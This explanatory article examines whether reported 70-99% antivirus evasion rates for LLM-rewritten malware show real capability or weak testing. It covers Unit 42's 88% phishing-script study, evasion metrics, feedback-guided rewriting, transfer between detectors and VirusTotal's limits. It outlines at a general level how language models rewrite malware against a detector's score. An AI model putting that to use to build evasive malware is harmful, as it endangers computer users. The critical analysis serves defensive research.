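# Do High Antivirus Evasion Rates for AI-Written Malware Show Capability or Weak Testing?

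## What does it mean to say that malware evaded antivirus software?

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords, locking files until the owner pays, or giving an intruder control of a computer. Antivirus software tries to detect and stop it. Malware authors have long altered their programs to avoid detection, and security researchers run experiments to measure how often that works. In some recent experiments, large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, altered or wrote the malware. In several of these, researchers reported that 70 to 99 percent of the resulting malware escaped detection.

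The usual measure is the evasion rate, the share of tested samples that a given detector fails to flag. A sample is a single malicious file, and a variant is a changed version of an existing one. An evasion rate means little unless the reader knows which detector and samples were used, because "antivirus" covers several defences that work in different ways and at different times.

### The defences a file meets

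For most files, the first check is static detection, which judges a file by its contents without running it. The antivirus product's scanning component, called its engine, may compare the file with signatures (patterns from known malware), apply rules of thumb about suspicious features, or use a machine-learning model trained on harmful and harmless programs.

Obfuscation, which changes how code looks but not what it does, works mainly against static scanning. Ordinary tools automated it long before language models could write code. Böke and Torka (2025), in *Digital Camouflage*, obfuscated code with compiler tools, which turn source code into runnable files, and found that language models serving as malware detectors then often misjudged it. Malicious programs seldom reach scanners undisguised. Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) gives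 the example of a banking trojan inside three outer layers of disguise. Professional testers expect such disguises, and AV-Comparatives (2025), an independent test laboratory, obfuscates and encrypts malicious code in its own simulated attacks. Getting a file past a static scan by changing how it looks is therefore not new, whether a person or a language model made the change.

If the antivirus engine on the computer can't determine whether a file is malicious, many products consult the vendor's servers. Microsoft says its antivirus sends information about an unknown file, or the file itself, to a cloud service. The service examines it with larger models, uses reputation data to link it to known bad sites or senders, and may run it in a sandbox (an isolated machine for observing suspicious programs). A new variant matches no old signature, but according to Microsoft's *What is a cloud security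 scan?*, the product holds back unfamiliar programs from the internet for this check.

Behavioural detection starts once the program runs. It is based on what the program does, such as the sequence of changes it makes to the system. Some products also scan the computer's memory for code that was disguised in the file on disk. Obfuscation helps much less here because, by definition, it does not change the program's behaviour.

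Companies often add endpoint detection and response (EDR) to their antivirus. EDR is software that watches activity on a computer and raises alerts or intervenes. Microsoft offers a mode in which its EDR removes malicious items that another vendor's antivirus missed. The customer's security team, which is also part of the defence, can review each action afterwards. AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) simulates an intrusion in 14 stages and grades whether an alert appeared and how usable the alerts are for human analysts.

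AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) shows how much the later layers matter. The laboratory scanned 10,000 recent malicious files with each of 20 consumer products, both offline and online, and then ran every file the scans had missed. On average, the products missed 8.8 percent of the files offline and 3.2 percent online, and after the remaining files had run, they had failed to protect the computer from 0.21 percent of all 10,000. The evasion rate for the same files and products therefore differs about forty-fold depending on the stage at which it is measured. The product with the weakest offline scan missed 43.9 percent of the files at that stage but failed to prevent or undo the damage from only 0.83 percent.

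Those files were widespread, and vendors had about a month between the end of collection and the test, so the results are weak evidence about malware that somebody has altered on purpose. AV-Comparatives' *APT Detection Coverage Test 2026* (2026) is more relevant. It used the tools of advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time. According to AAP's *AV-Comparatives Publishes APT Detection Coverage 2026 for Consumers* (2026), every product detected more than 99 percent of the original samples when they ran. When the laboratory changed the samples slightly, without altering their malicious behaviour, detection fell for some products. So alteration does help an attacker, and there is no mention of a language model being used to make these changes.

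The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, recommends testing the whole product for this reason. A product's layers work together, and testing one component doesn't show how they interact. AMTSO's *Whole-Product Testing Guidelines* (2016) also require testers to define success, because a product might stop a program from starting, or let it start and then restore the system. A static scan would record the second case as a miss. The guidelines also note that a cloud-based product may miss the first few sightings of a threat and block the rest, so a single scan can understate its protection.

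### Four quantities that all go by the name of evasion

Even when researchers test the same layer, they count evasion in different ways. Many use a multi-engine scanner, which runs many vendors' engines on one submitted file. The best known is VirusTotal, whose engines may be configured differently from the products on sale. A file's detection ratio is the share of engines that flag it.

Suppose a model rewrites one piece of malware five times, and five antivirus engines scan the original and the five variants. The results below are invented.

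| File | Engine A | Engine B | Engine C | Engine D | Engine E | Detection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | flag | flag | flag | flag | miss | 4/5 = 80% |
| Variant 1 | miss | flag | flag | flag | miss | 3/5 = 60% |
| Variant 2 | miss | flag | flag | flag | miss | 3/5 = 60% |
| Variant 3 | miss | flag | flag | flag | miss | 3/5 = 60% |
| Variant 4 | miss | flag | flag | flag | miss | 3/5 = 60% |
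| Variant 5 | flag | flag | miss | flag | miss | 3/5 = 60% |

Four calculations on this one table give four different results:

| Quantity | Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion rate against one detector (engine A) | variants that the engine missed ÷ variants tested | 4 ÷ 5 | 80% |
| Average miss rate over several engines | sum of the engines' evasion rates ÷ number of engines | (80 + 0 + 20 + 0 + 100) ÷ 5 | 40% |
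| Fall in the detection ratio | original's ratio − mean ratio of the variants | 80% − 60% | 20 percentage points |
| Share of variants that fewer engines flag | variants with a lower ratio than the original ÷ variants tested | 5 ÷ 5 | 100% |

Someone could truthfully write in a press release that AI rewriting reduced detection in 100 percent of cases, even though three of the five engines still detected each variant, though not always the same three. B and D detected every variant, so their customers were safe throughout. E's customers were unprotected, but the rewriting didn't cause that, because E had also missed the original.

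Of the 40 percent average miss rate, 20 points were therefore there before the model changed anything, and the other 20 are the fall in the detection ratio. For each detector, *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* (2023) discards the files that the detector missed in their original form. Under that rule, engine E drops out of the invented example, and the average miss rate over the other four engines is 25 percent.

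Published studies report all four quantities. In *From Large Language Models to Adversarial Malware*, He, Yan and colleagues (2025) report an evasion rate of 98.62 percent against one research classifier (a machine-learning detector built for experiments, not a complete product) and an average miss rate of 89.92 percent over 12 engines on VirusTotal. The average comes from 500 files drawn from those that had already evaded the research classifier. It describes those files fairly, but we can't use it to estimate how often the engines would miss files that weren't selected this way.

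An average evasion rate can also hide large differences between products. In *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023), which involved no language model, one automated method evaded the tested products between 19.02 and 67.23 percent of the time, depending on the product. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that most of ten leading products resisted its altered samples well, while certain other engines on VirusTotal missed many of them fairly consistently. Testing the same malware against a different mix of engines would therefore change the average.

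*LLMalMorph* (2025) produced 618 variants of ten Windows malware programs. Of these, 449 (72.7 percent) triggered detections from fewer VirusTotal engines than the originals did. For one of the ten programs, the detection ratio fell from 83.0 percent to an average of 72.2 percent across its variants, so on average most engines still detected them. The 72.7 percent figure counts a drop of one engine out of seventy the same as a drop of forty. The researchers scanned each file three times and averaged the results because the number of responding engines varies from scan to scan. Where a rewrite made no real difference, this variation alone could put up to about half the variants slightly below the original.

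The same experiment shows how percentage points and percent get mixed up. For another of the ten programs, the detection ratio fell from 72.009 percent to an average of 40.708 percent, which the paper calls "31.301% lower". The difference is 31.301 percentage points, but relative to its starting value the ratio fell by 43.5 percent (31.301 ÷ 72.009). The result can also be stated as the share of engines that missed the file, which more than doubled from 28.0 to 59.3 percent. All three statements describe the same change, though a reader who saw them separately would probably not realize it.

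An evasion rate also depends on its denominator. Saha and Shukla (2025), in *MalGEN*, asked language models for malicious programs under 1,920 combinations of goal, model and operating system. The attempts yielded 977 executable files, of which 45.71 percent went undetected, or about 23 percent of all attempts. The higher rate is relevant for assessing the detectors, and the lower one for estimating how often a request produces an undetected program.

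All of these numbers also depend on how readily the detector flags files. A false positive is a harmless file that a detector flags as malicious. A detector that flagged everything would have an evasion rate of zero but would be useless, so AV-Comparatives also tests products on clean files. In its 2026 test, the number of false positives ranged from 2 to 54, with an average of 14, and the product with the most also had the weakest offline scan.

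Developers of research classifiers choose the trade-off between missed malware and false alarms by setting the score above which a file counts as malware. *LLMalMorph* set three classifiers to flag only 0.1 percent of harmless files. At that setting, two of the three flagged none of the ten original malware programs, so a careless report could have claimed total evasion of both without modifying the malware. The researchers instead reported results for the third classifier alone, on the four originals it flagged. Their abstract gives success rates against this classifier of "up to 91%", the highest of 24 combinations of program and type of rewriting. In 15 of the 24, no variant evaded it.

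### Three jobs for the language model

"LLM-written malware" is a loose label, since the models in these experiments do quite different work.

In Saha and Shukla's system, models write a program from a goal described in ordinary language. They break the goal into tasks, write code for each and join the pieces. Most people probably imagine AI-written malware being made this way. This job demands the most of the model. Saha and Shukla used small models, none larger than seven billion parameters, and the 943 attempts that produced no executable file give some idea of how difficult the job was for these models.

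Rewriting malware is a different task because the harmful design comes from the original author. In *LLMalMorph*, a model rewrites the source code of working malware piece by piece, and a human expert repairs what no longer compiles, which took 13.67 hours in all. The survey *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) describes an earlier experiment of this type, in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo produced 400 variants from four kinds of malware. The experimenters tested 160 of them on six antivirus products, using both file scanning and behaviour monitoring, and the results varied a good deal by product and kind of malware.

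He and colleagues give the model the much narrower job of choosing among ready-made file changes, which conventional code written by people then carries out. The model writes no malware. It receives a menu of changes and a record of how earlier choices worked, and it can only answer with a single choice from the menu. A high evasion rate here might mean that the model chose well or that most choices from the menu would have worked.

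### Two readings of a high rate

When a study reports that 90 percent of samples evaded detection, the model may be so good at disguising malware that the samples would also evade other defences. Or the test may be weak, because almost any change to a sample would get it past the detector. Both can be partly true of the same experiment, and the evasion rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

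A baseline, the result without the language model, would help most. If ordinary obfuscation or random choice gets 85 percent of the same samples past the same detector with the same number of attempts, a model that reaches 90 percent has added five percentage points, whereas it has added 80 if the baseline is 10 percent. The baseline should match the model's task. A model that rewrites code should be compared with a conventional obfuscation tool, and one that picks from a menu with a random or simple automatic chooser. For a model that writes whole programs, the natural comparison is a person of similar skill with the tools already available, and the difference between the two is the model's uplift.

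Researchers can also test the same files against a complete antivirus product with its cloud service and behavioural detection switched on. This product should start to catch files that evaded the first scanner only because it was weak, while files from a capable model should evade it more often. The files must also still work as malware, because missing a broken program is not a mistake that matters. If a much stronger model scores no higher than a weak one on the same test, the test was probably too easy to separate them.

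High evasion rates can arise without AI, which is good reason to take the weak-test reading seriously. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) made harmless edits to 1,000 malicious files without using a language model, and 783 of them (78.3 percent) got past one commercial antivirus product. That rate is well inside the range that recent studies report for AI. The same kind of editing got only 3 and 20 files past two research classifiers. Detectors have changed since 2018, so the 78.3 percent figure cannot serve as a baseline today.

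## Which detector was defeated in the study behind the 88 percent figure?

In December 2024, Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t*. The study is about malicious code that a language model had rewritten. The code was in JavaScript, the language that runs inside web pages, and the examples come from phishing pages, which imitate real login pages to steal passwords. The team reported that its rewriting worked 88 percent of the time.

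### What the 88 percent counts

The detector was a static one from Palo Alto Networks, built on deep learning (a neural network trained on many examples). Unit 42 names two such models that it developed, IUPG and PhishingJS, as the kind of detector it wanted to evade, but it does not specify which one the 88 percent refers to.

Unit 42's *PhishingJS* describes the second model, which the company trained on about 120,000 phishing scripts and 300,000 harmless ones. The model scores each script from 0 (harmless) to 1 (phishing), and the company applies thresholds to the score before it lists a web address as dangerous. The model runs in Advanced URL Filtering, a paid cloud service that blocks harmful web pages. Whichever model the team used, the team tested a single component on its own, not a complete antivirus product.

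The team used repeated rewriting, guided by a score from the same model that the scripts had to evade. A separate tool compared each rewrite's behaviour with the original's, and the team discarded any that differed. This process changed the model's verdict from malicious to harmless for 88 percent of a few hundred malicious scripts. The figure is a sound evasion rate against this one model. Scripts that the model had missed all along do not inflate it, because their verdicts could not change in that direction, and the sample is large enough to keep the margin of sampling error to roughly four percentage points.

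There is much less evidence about other vendors' detectors. Unit 42 shows one phishing script that 13 engines on VirusTotal flagged in its original form. No engine flagged the rewritten version, either at first or four days later. The company's own model scored the original at almost exactly 1 and the rewritten version below 0.01. In the study's summary, Unit 42 also reports significant reductions in the number of vendors that detected each sample, but it gives no average and doesn't say how many scripts it uploaded.

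### How one model became "detection"

The security news site The Hacker News covered the study in *AI to Generate 10,000+ Malware Variants* (2024). The aggregator Cyware's listing of that article keeps a longer version of the headline, *AI Could Generate 10,000 Malware Variants, Evading Detection in 88% of Case* (2024), which names no detector and combines numbers from two experiments. The 88 percent covers a few hundred scripts, while the 10,000 variants were a separate set that Unit 42 made to retrain its model. Unit 42 published no evasion rate for those variants.

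In the body of the article, The Hacker News correctly attributed the 88 percent to the company's own classifier. It then added that "such rewritten JavaScript artifacts" also evade other analysers on VirusTotal, but that result came from only one script.

Raywood, in *LLM Could Generate Thousands of Malware Variants* for the trade magazine SC Media UK, cited The Hacker News and dropped the remaining qualification. He reported that the new variants could "circumvent detection in VirusTotal" and evade "deep learning models in 88 percent of tests". This wording extended a result for one script and one company's model to deep-learning models in general and to a whole class of malware that gets past VirusTotal, which most readers would take to mean antivirus software generally. Unit 42 is partly responsible for this, since its own summary had already made a broad claim about VirusTotal without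 figures to support it.

### The obfuscation tool and the retraining

Unit 42 argues that language models disguise code better than ordinary obfuscation tools do. Defenders know these tools well, and the tools change code in predefined ways, so their output is easy to recognise. A language model's rewrites look more like a programmer's work. To support this, the team rewrote a random selection of scripts with a language model and with an obfuscation tool, then measured the entropy, or randomness, of the text. The language model's scripts were much closer in entropy to the originals than the tool's were.

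This is decent evidence that the rewrites look natural, but not about detection. Unit 42 reports no detection rate for the tool's scripts, so the 88 percent has no baseline. Although unusual entropy might make a detector more likely to flag a script, a detector that flagged everything the tool produced would raise many false alarms, because the tool has more than 180,000 downloads a week, presumably for mostly innocent purposes.

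The retraining experiment is more informative. Unit 42 took phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier, made 10,000 rewritten versions and added them to the model's training data. It then tested the retrained model on real malicious scripts from 2022 and later, and the detection rate rose by 10 percent. Unit 42 doesn't give the rates before and after, so the 10 percent could be in percentage points or relative to the old rate.

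The test scripts were real and newer than the training data, so the gain from retraining can't come only from learning to recognise one language model's style. Unit 42 suggests that retraining made the classifier less sensitive to surface changes. If that is right, the original model had a correctable weakness, and some of the 88 percent reflects that weakness more than the language model's ability. Unit 42 reports no result for the obvious follow-up test, repeating the rewriting against the retrained model.

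The company put the retrained detector into Advanced URL Filtering, so the study also advertises a product. A vendor has an interest in making a threat look serious and its own answer look effective. But an 88 percent failure rate makes the company's own model look bad, and the company has not consistently emphasized the threat. In August 2026, Unit 42 reported that only 12 of 405 AI-linked malware samples had appeared on computers it protects, and that it had blocked every attempted delivery to a customer.

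### Why feedback from the tested detector inflates the rate

Suppose that any single rewrite of a script has a 10 percent chance of getting past detector A and, independently, a 10 percent chance of getting past detector B. An attacker makes up to 20 rewrites, shows each one to A, and keeps the first that A lets through. If *p* is the chance for one rewrite and *n* is the number of rewrites, the chance that at least one succeeds is

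1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

The attacker can truthfully report an evasion rate of 88 percent against A. The same scripts evade B, which gave no feedback, only 10 percent of the time. The rates differ because the attacker had 20 chances against A and one against B, not because the rewriting was any better.

The example is artificial and was built to match Unit 42's figure. A search guided by a score should need fewer attempts than blind retrying. Real detectors also aren't independent. They learn from overlapping collections of malware, so a script that evades one is more likely than average to evade another. Researchers call this transfer and can measure it with a held-out detector, one that wasn't used to make the samples. If the samples evade the held-out detector nearly as often as the first one, the rewriting has probably removed something detectors generally rely on. If the held-out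 detector catches most of them, the search has mainly found peculiarities of the first detector.

Unit 42 concludes from the VirusTotal example that the attack transfers from its own model to other analysers. The script's detections fell from 13 to none, which is striking. As far as the study describes, the other vendors' engines had supplied no feedback, so they were a held-out test for this script, and the result shows that the attack transfers for at least one script.

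One script can't establish an evasion rate, and Unit 42 chose which one to show. Even if only one rewritten script in twenty had escaped every engine on VirusTotal, a few hundred scripts would have supplied ten or more examples to choose from. Unit 42 also reports no comparison with a simpler rewrite. Some of the 13 engines may have detected the original by matching its exact text, so almost any thorough rewrite could have evaded them.

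### How well evasion transfers

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *REPLICANT*, which tested altered Android malware against seven machine-learning detectors. They used no language model. Their program learned by trial and error to alter malware so that it evaded a stand-in detector, and they then ran the program against a different target detector. They counted only malware that every detector had caught in its original form.

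The researchers compared two kinds of attacker. One took samples that had evaded the stand-in and tried them on the target without further changes. The other kept altering each sample while testing it against the target, which it could query up to 20 times. Each query revealed only whether the target had flagged the sample, not the score.

| How the target differed from the stand-in | Evasion rate of finished samples | Evasion rate with up to 20 verdicts from the target |
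|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Type of model | 44.7% | 87.4% |
| Features of the app that the detector examines | 42.5% | 78.8% |
| Type of model, features and training period | 41.3% | 73.0% |

Even when the target had the same design as the stand-in and differed only in its training data, about four in ten finished samples failed. The hardest of the seven targets missed 4.2 percent of samples when everything differed, compared with 41.1 percent when the attacker could ask for verdicts. Commercial products could be even harder to evade, because all seven research detectors were trained on one collection of Google Play apps, and a vendor's private data would probably overlap less.

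Access to the detector mattered more than the program's training. Across all the combinations, a version that made random choices but could get 20 verdicts from the detector evaded detection 59.4 percent of the time, compared with 43.3 percent for the trained program's finished samples. An experiment that lets a language model query the detector being tested can therefore produce a high evasion rate even if the model's choices are poor.

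A rate obtained with feedback still applies to real attackers who buy a security product and test malware against it before an attack. The right-hand column is the relevant one for them. Their testing carries a risk if the product sends unfamiliar files to the vendor's cloud service, because the vendor may then see the failed attempts.

Some evidence suggests that an attacker's search method also affects transfer. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, found that attacks which improve a sample over many steps tend to overfit the stand-in, exploiting quirks that other detectors don't share. A method that calculates its change in a single step transferred better. Transferability scores in the study reached about 0.8, so transfer isn't always poor. Unit 42 also rewrote its samples in steps, which is a reason to expect some overfitting. But a language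 model rewrites code much more freely than these mathematical attacks do, so the finding may not apply.

### Research classifiers as stand-ins for products

Academic researchers often use one of two public detectors instead of a commercial product. MalConv is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. EMBER, published in 2018, is a dataset of features from 1.1 million Windows programs, such as their size and the functions they import, and it comes with a ready-made classifier. Researchers can run both detectors on their own machines and get as many scores as they like. This makes the detectors convenient for experiments but also especially exposed to the feedback problem.

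Judging by *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, the 2018 EMBER classifier is now a poor stand-in for current antivirus software. Before the files were altered, EMBER flagged only 42.1 percent of the malware in one collection and 73.4 percent in another. A newer classifier, EMBER2024, flagged 97.6 percent of the first collection. The researchers then altered the files with several automated tools, none of them a language model, and used EMBER's score to choose among the results. Of the files that EMBER had originally flagged, 98.35 percent in the first collection and 92.20 percent in the second then evaded it.

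The same tools had little success against EMBER2024. Those that had targeted EMBER also transferred poorly to commercial engines, where tools that had worked against other classifiers generally did better.

The researchers also trained new classifiers on data from the two malware collections, using the same features and type of model as EMBER. Of the altered files, 26.1 percent evaded the new classifier for the first collection and 72.9 percent evaded the one for the second. More than 92 percent in each collection evaded the original EMBER classifier. The new classifiers had the advantage of training on closely related malware, and the researchers attribute the 26.1 percent figure to a lack of variety in the first collection. Still, the evasion rate depended heavily on the training data, even with the same design.

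An earlier tool that the paper reviews shows an even steeper decline. It evaded EMBER 53.84 percent of the time, MalConv 11.41 percent, and commercial engines on VirusTotal 2.31 percent on average. When it chose its changes at random, it evaded the commercial engines 11.65 percent of the time, so what it had learned from EMBER apparently made it less effective against them.

Malware that evades MalConv may not evade even a retrained version of it. *Phantomware* (2026) retrained MalConv with artificially varied malware and then tested it on 1,961 samples made to evade the original version. The retrained model caught 1,886 of them, or 96 percent. However, those samples were made using feedback from the original, and an attacker who could query the retrained model would probably do better.

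Defenders can also make a detector look stronger than it is by testing it on the same attacks they used to train it. *Phantomware* criticises the evaluation of an earlier detector for this reason. McFadden and colleagues measured the effect by retraining detectors against half of the changes available to an attacker. An attacker with full access to the detector succeeded 8.7 percent of the time when limited to that half, and 91.3 percent of the time when all the changes were available. Unit 42 avoided this error by testing its retrained model on later scripts from real attacks.

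Tests on research classifiers do not always exaggerate an attacker's chances. In the 2018 experiment with harmless edits, these classifiers were far harder to evade than a commercial product. In tests by He and colleagues, files that had already evaded a research classifier had an average miss rate of 89.92 percent on VirusTotal, which also suggests that evasion sometimes transfers to other detectors at a high rate.

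Another tool reviewed in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reportedly evaded EMBER 98.67 percent of the time and two commercial products 92.63 and 98.52 percent of the time. The paper quotes these rates together with the time the tools needed, so the tool probably worked against the products directly and had their feedback. A competing tool evaded EMBER 74.26 percent of the time but the same two products only 17.33 and 14.93 percent of the time. Among tools that evaded EMBER more than half the time, the reported rates against commercial detectors range from about 2 to 98 percent.

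## Can VirusTotal results measure evasion?

Researchers who want to know how commercial antivirus software reacts to a file often upload it to VirusTotal, as Unit 42, the *LLMalMorph* team, and He and colleagues all did. This is easier than buying dozens of products, installing each on its own computer and keeping them all up to date. But VirusTotal returns verdicts from engines running on servers, and people usually use those verdicts to make claims about products on customers' computers.

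### What happens to an uploaded file

According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service passes files and web addresses to more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists. Some vendors supply an engine for VirusTotal to run, while others receive the file and send back a verdict, as Zhu, Shi and colleagues explain in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), a year-long study of the service.

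VirusTotal may not rescan a file it has seen before. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) explains that VirusTotal first calculates the file's hash, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes, and searches its database for it. Only unknown files go on to the vendors' engines. A rewritten variant always has a new hash, so the engines scan it at once. The original malware is probably in the database already, and its stored report may be months old. A researcher who compares the two without requesting a rescan of the original is comparing engine results from different dates.

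An engine can also fail to give a verdict. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) lists eight possible outcomes, including "timeout", "failure" and "type-unsupported", which means the engine does not handle that type of file. The researchers found 97 engines in 971,000 reports on Android apps. They dropped those that returned "type-unsupported" more than 90 percent of the time, which left 66.

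These non-answers can change the detection ratio even when the file stays the same. Suppose 70 engines scan a file and 35 flag it, or 50 percent. On the next scan, five of those 35 time out. The ratio is then 30 ÷ 65, or 46 percent, if the researcher leaves them out, and 30 ÷ 70, or 43 percent, if the researcher counts them as misses.

### The service's own objection to comparative tests

After a news story reported that only one of 33 products had blocked a piece of malicious code "in VirusTotal's tests", VirusTotal (2007) replied that it had run no such test. It said again that its service "was not designed as a tool to perform AV comparative analyses".

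VirusTotal gave two main reasons against using its results to compare antivirus products. Its engines were command-line versions, which lack the behavioural analysis and firewalls of some desktop products. It also ran desktop engines alongside engines for the network perimeter, where vendors can use more aggressive settings because users notice false alarms less. VirusTotal said a proper comparison would run each sample on a real computer with each product installed, and it knew of no test at the time that met its requirements.

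The warning had little effect. Stevens (2008), in *Only X Out of 32 Antivirus Products Detect This!*, complained that people who wrote such headlines had usually only uploaded the malware to VirusTotal, not tried it on 32 protected computers. Sixteen years later, reporters covering Unit 42's 88 percent figure made much the same unsupported inference.

Some of the 2007 description may be out of date, but VirusTotal still says that vendors "very often" configure their engines specially for the service, with stronger heuristics (rules of thumb about suspicious features), connections to the vendor's cloud, or beta signatures. These changes should make an engine on VirusTotal catch more than the product on sale, while the missing behavioural layer should make it catch less. The documentation therefore doesn't show whether a VirusTotal result overstates or understates what the product would catch.

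Settings also vary from one multi-engine scanner to another. OPSWAT, which runs a competing service, turns off cloud scanning in its engines for data privacy and notes that other services may leave it on. So the same vendor's engine could miss a file on one service and flag it on another.

### Uploading a sample changes the test

VirusTotal shares its results with the participating vendors, who use them to improve their detection, and it may share the files themselves with paying customers. This sharing is a large part of the service's value to defenders, but it is a problem for experimenters because testing a sample may change how the engines respond to it later.

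A team might have a language model rewrite some malware in January and upload the variants, then put the same malware through an ordinary obfuscation tool in March and upload those files too. By then the vendors have had two months to study the January variants, which share the same harmful core. If the tool's files are detected more often, the reason may be that they were uploaded second. The same problem arises over a shorter period when a model repeatedly rewrites a file and checks each version on VirusTotal.

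Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is for studies of AI-written malware. It could be small, since a few hundred research samples may get no special attention among the more than two million files VirusTotal says it analyses each day.

Researchers can't avoid the problem by scanning privately. VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* describes a paid option that keeps a file on VirusTotal's own systems and normally deletes it after 24 hours. The report includes sandbox results, an analysis of the file's structure and matches with community-written detection rules, but not the antivirus verdicts that an evasion study needs.

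Criminals can test malware on services other than VirusTotal. A paper on the use and misuse of multi-engine scanners (ESET, 2011) lists "blackhat" services among those in operation. If a testing service doesn't send samples to antivirus vendors, the vendors can't use them to improve detection. Detection of a research sample may therefore rise faster after an upload to VirusTotal than detection of a criminal's sample would after private testing.

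### How much the verdicts move

Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 research papers from 2008 to 2018 that relied on VirusTotal. Most used it to sort files into malicious and harmless, and four used it to show that obfuscating malware worked. In 104 of the papers, the researchers collected the results only once and did not account for later changes.

To find out what a snapshot misses, the team chose 14,423 Windows files that users first submitted on August 31, 2018. About half of the files had detections from at least one engine that day, and the rest had none. The team had VirusTotal rescan every file daily for 396 days, apart from 18 days lost to technical problems, and analysed the verdicts of 65 engines.

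The engines changed their verdicts 2.57 million times. About 68 percent of these changes were part of short-lived reversals, in which an engine switched its verdict and switched back the next day, sometimes several times in a row. A single engine's verdict on a file was fairly stable from day to day, differing from the previous one less than 1 percent of the time across some 342 million verdicts. But each file had 65 verdicts, and on average one of them changed every two days, so the total number of detections seldom stayed the same for long.

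Two-thirds of the changes followed an update to the engine. In another 15 percent, the engine had the same version number and update date on both days but returned different verdicts, which the researchers could not explain. About 3 percent came from copies of the same engine being out of sync on VirusTotal's servers. On one day, such a mismatch caused a single engine to change its verdict on 3,739 files, a quarter of the collection, and then change back. Any evasion study that scanned its samples that day would have recorded this error as a real result.

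Even fifty days after the first scan, only 9.4 percent of the files had verdicts that no engine would change again during the study. Zhu and colleagues recommend scanning on three consecutive days, which exposes most of the brief reversals. *LLMalMorph* partly met this recommendation by scanning each file three times.

Ordinary flicker could easily explain a fall of one or two detections, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 13 to none, like that of Unit 42's phishing script.

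These figures are for Windows files in 2018 and 2019, and how much verdicts change depends on the type of file. In a shorter check, the same team found that about 60 percent of 2,071 Android apps had no verdict changes in 46 days. Later studies were much larger. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) returned to the same subject in *Re-measuring the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines from Millions of Samples*, and *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024) used 635,000 malware samples from a public exchange.

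### How many detections count as detected

VirusTotal reports each engine's result and leaves the overall judgement to the user. Researchers usually set a threshold *t* and treat a file as malicious if at least *t* engines flag it. In Zhu and colleagues' survey, 50 of the 93 papers that explained their method used a threshold of one.

That was a poor choice. With a threshold of one, the overall verdict changed at some point during the year for 41.6 percent of the 14,423 files, compared with only 3.1 percent with a threshold of two. The verdict was reasonably steady across a wide middle range of thresholds but became unstable again at the top, changing for 30.2 percent of files at a threshold of 40 and 45 percent at 50.

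This result matters for evasion studies because a single detection is enough to change a file's status from undetected to detected. Of the files that every engine passed on the first day, 81 percent later had at least one detection. Most of those detections were isolated. Subtracting the files that never had a detection from those that never had two on the same day leaves 5,623 files, or 39 percent of the collection, that had one detection at some point but never two at once. Many of these files were presumably harmless and the lone detections false alarms. Still, the step from zero detections to one is the noisiest on the scale, which makes "fully undetected" a weak measure of evasion.

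More recent work on malware collections tends to use a threshold of four detections. *MH-1M* (2025), a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends four because higher thresholds made the label more trustworthy in tests but missed much more malware. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* also uses four, mainly by convention. The choice affects a modest share of files. Of the submissions that IMDEA Software (2023) examined with the Norton Research Group, 47 percent counted as malicious with a threshold of one and 41 percent with a threshold of four, so about one in eight of the files with any detection had fewer than four.

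A threshold of four makes sense for someone who is building a collection and doesn't know which files are malicious, because it prevents a harmless program from being labelled as malware when one or two engines make a mistake. In an evasion test, the researcher already knows that the original is malware, and a variant that still works is malware too, so there is little risk of a false positive. A threshold of four would count that variant as having evaded detection even if three engines had correctly flagged it, while a threshold of one would count it as detected even if 69 of 70 engines had missed it. People normally run one antivirus product, so a separate evasion rate for each engine is a better measure of their risk than a rate based on either threshold.

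*Maat* (2020) argues that fixed thresholds are unsustainable because VirusTotal keeps changing its set of scanners. During Zhu and colleagues' study, nine engines joined and four left. A threshold of four detections, or a ratio of 50 percent, therefore means something slightly different in two papers written a few years apart.

### Seventy engines are not seventy independent tests

Many of VirusTotal's engines are related, so a rewritten file that 50 of 70 engines miss may have passed fewer than 50 independent tests. *ClarAVy* (2025) lists the main reasons: vendors license engines to each other, one company owns several products, and some products copy others' results. The paper's tool, which identifies the family a piece of malware belongs to, counts matching answers from related engines as a single vote.

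Zhu and colleagues looked for such groups by comparing the engines' sequences of verdicts over time. Under a strict definition of similarity, 16 of the 65 engines fell into five groups. The largest had six engines, and any two of them had almost identical sequences for about 98 percent of the files. Three groups were pairs with a known business connection, which suggests that the method works. The remaining group of four included engines from separate companies with no obvious reason to agree so closely. Under a looser definition, 28 engines formed one large group.

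Counting each group once reduces the 65 engines to 54 under the strict definition and 38 under the looser one. If a rewrite defeats a single technology shared by six engines, the detection ratio falls by 6 ÷ 65, or about 9 percentage points. That is close to the 10.8-point fall that *LLMalMorph* reported for one of its programs.

Overlapping training data also ties engines in different groups together. Statisticians have a standard formula for this situation. If *n* verdicts all have the same correlation *ρ* with each other, their average carries as much information as

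*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent verdicts. With 70 engines and a correlation of only 0.1, the result is 70 ÷ 7.9, or about nine. The 0.1 is invented, and real correlations differ from pair to pair, but the example shows how quickly a mild tendency to agree uses up the apparent advantage of a large panel.

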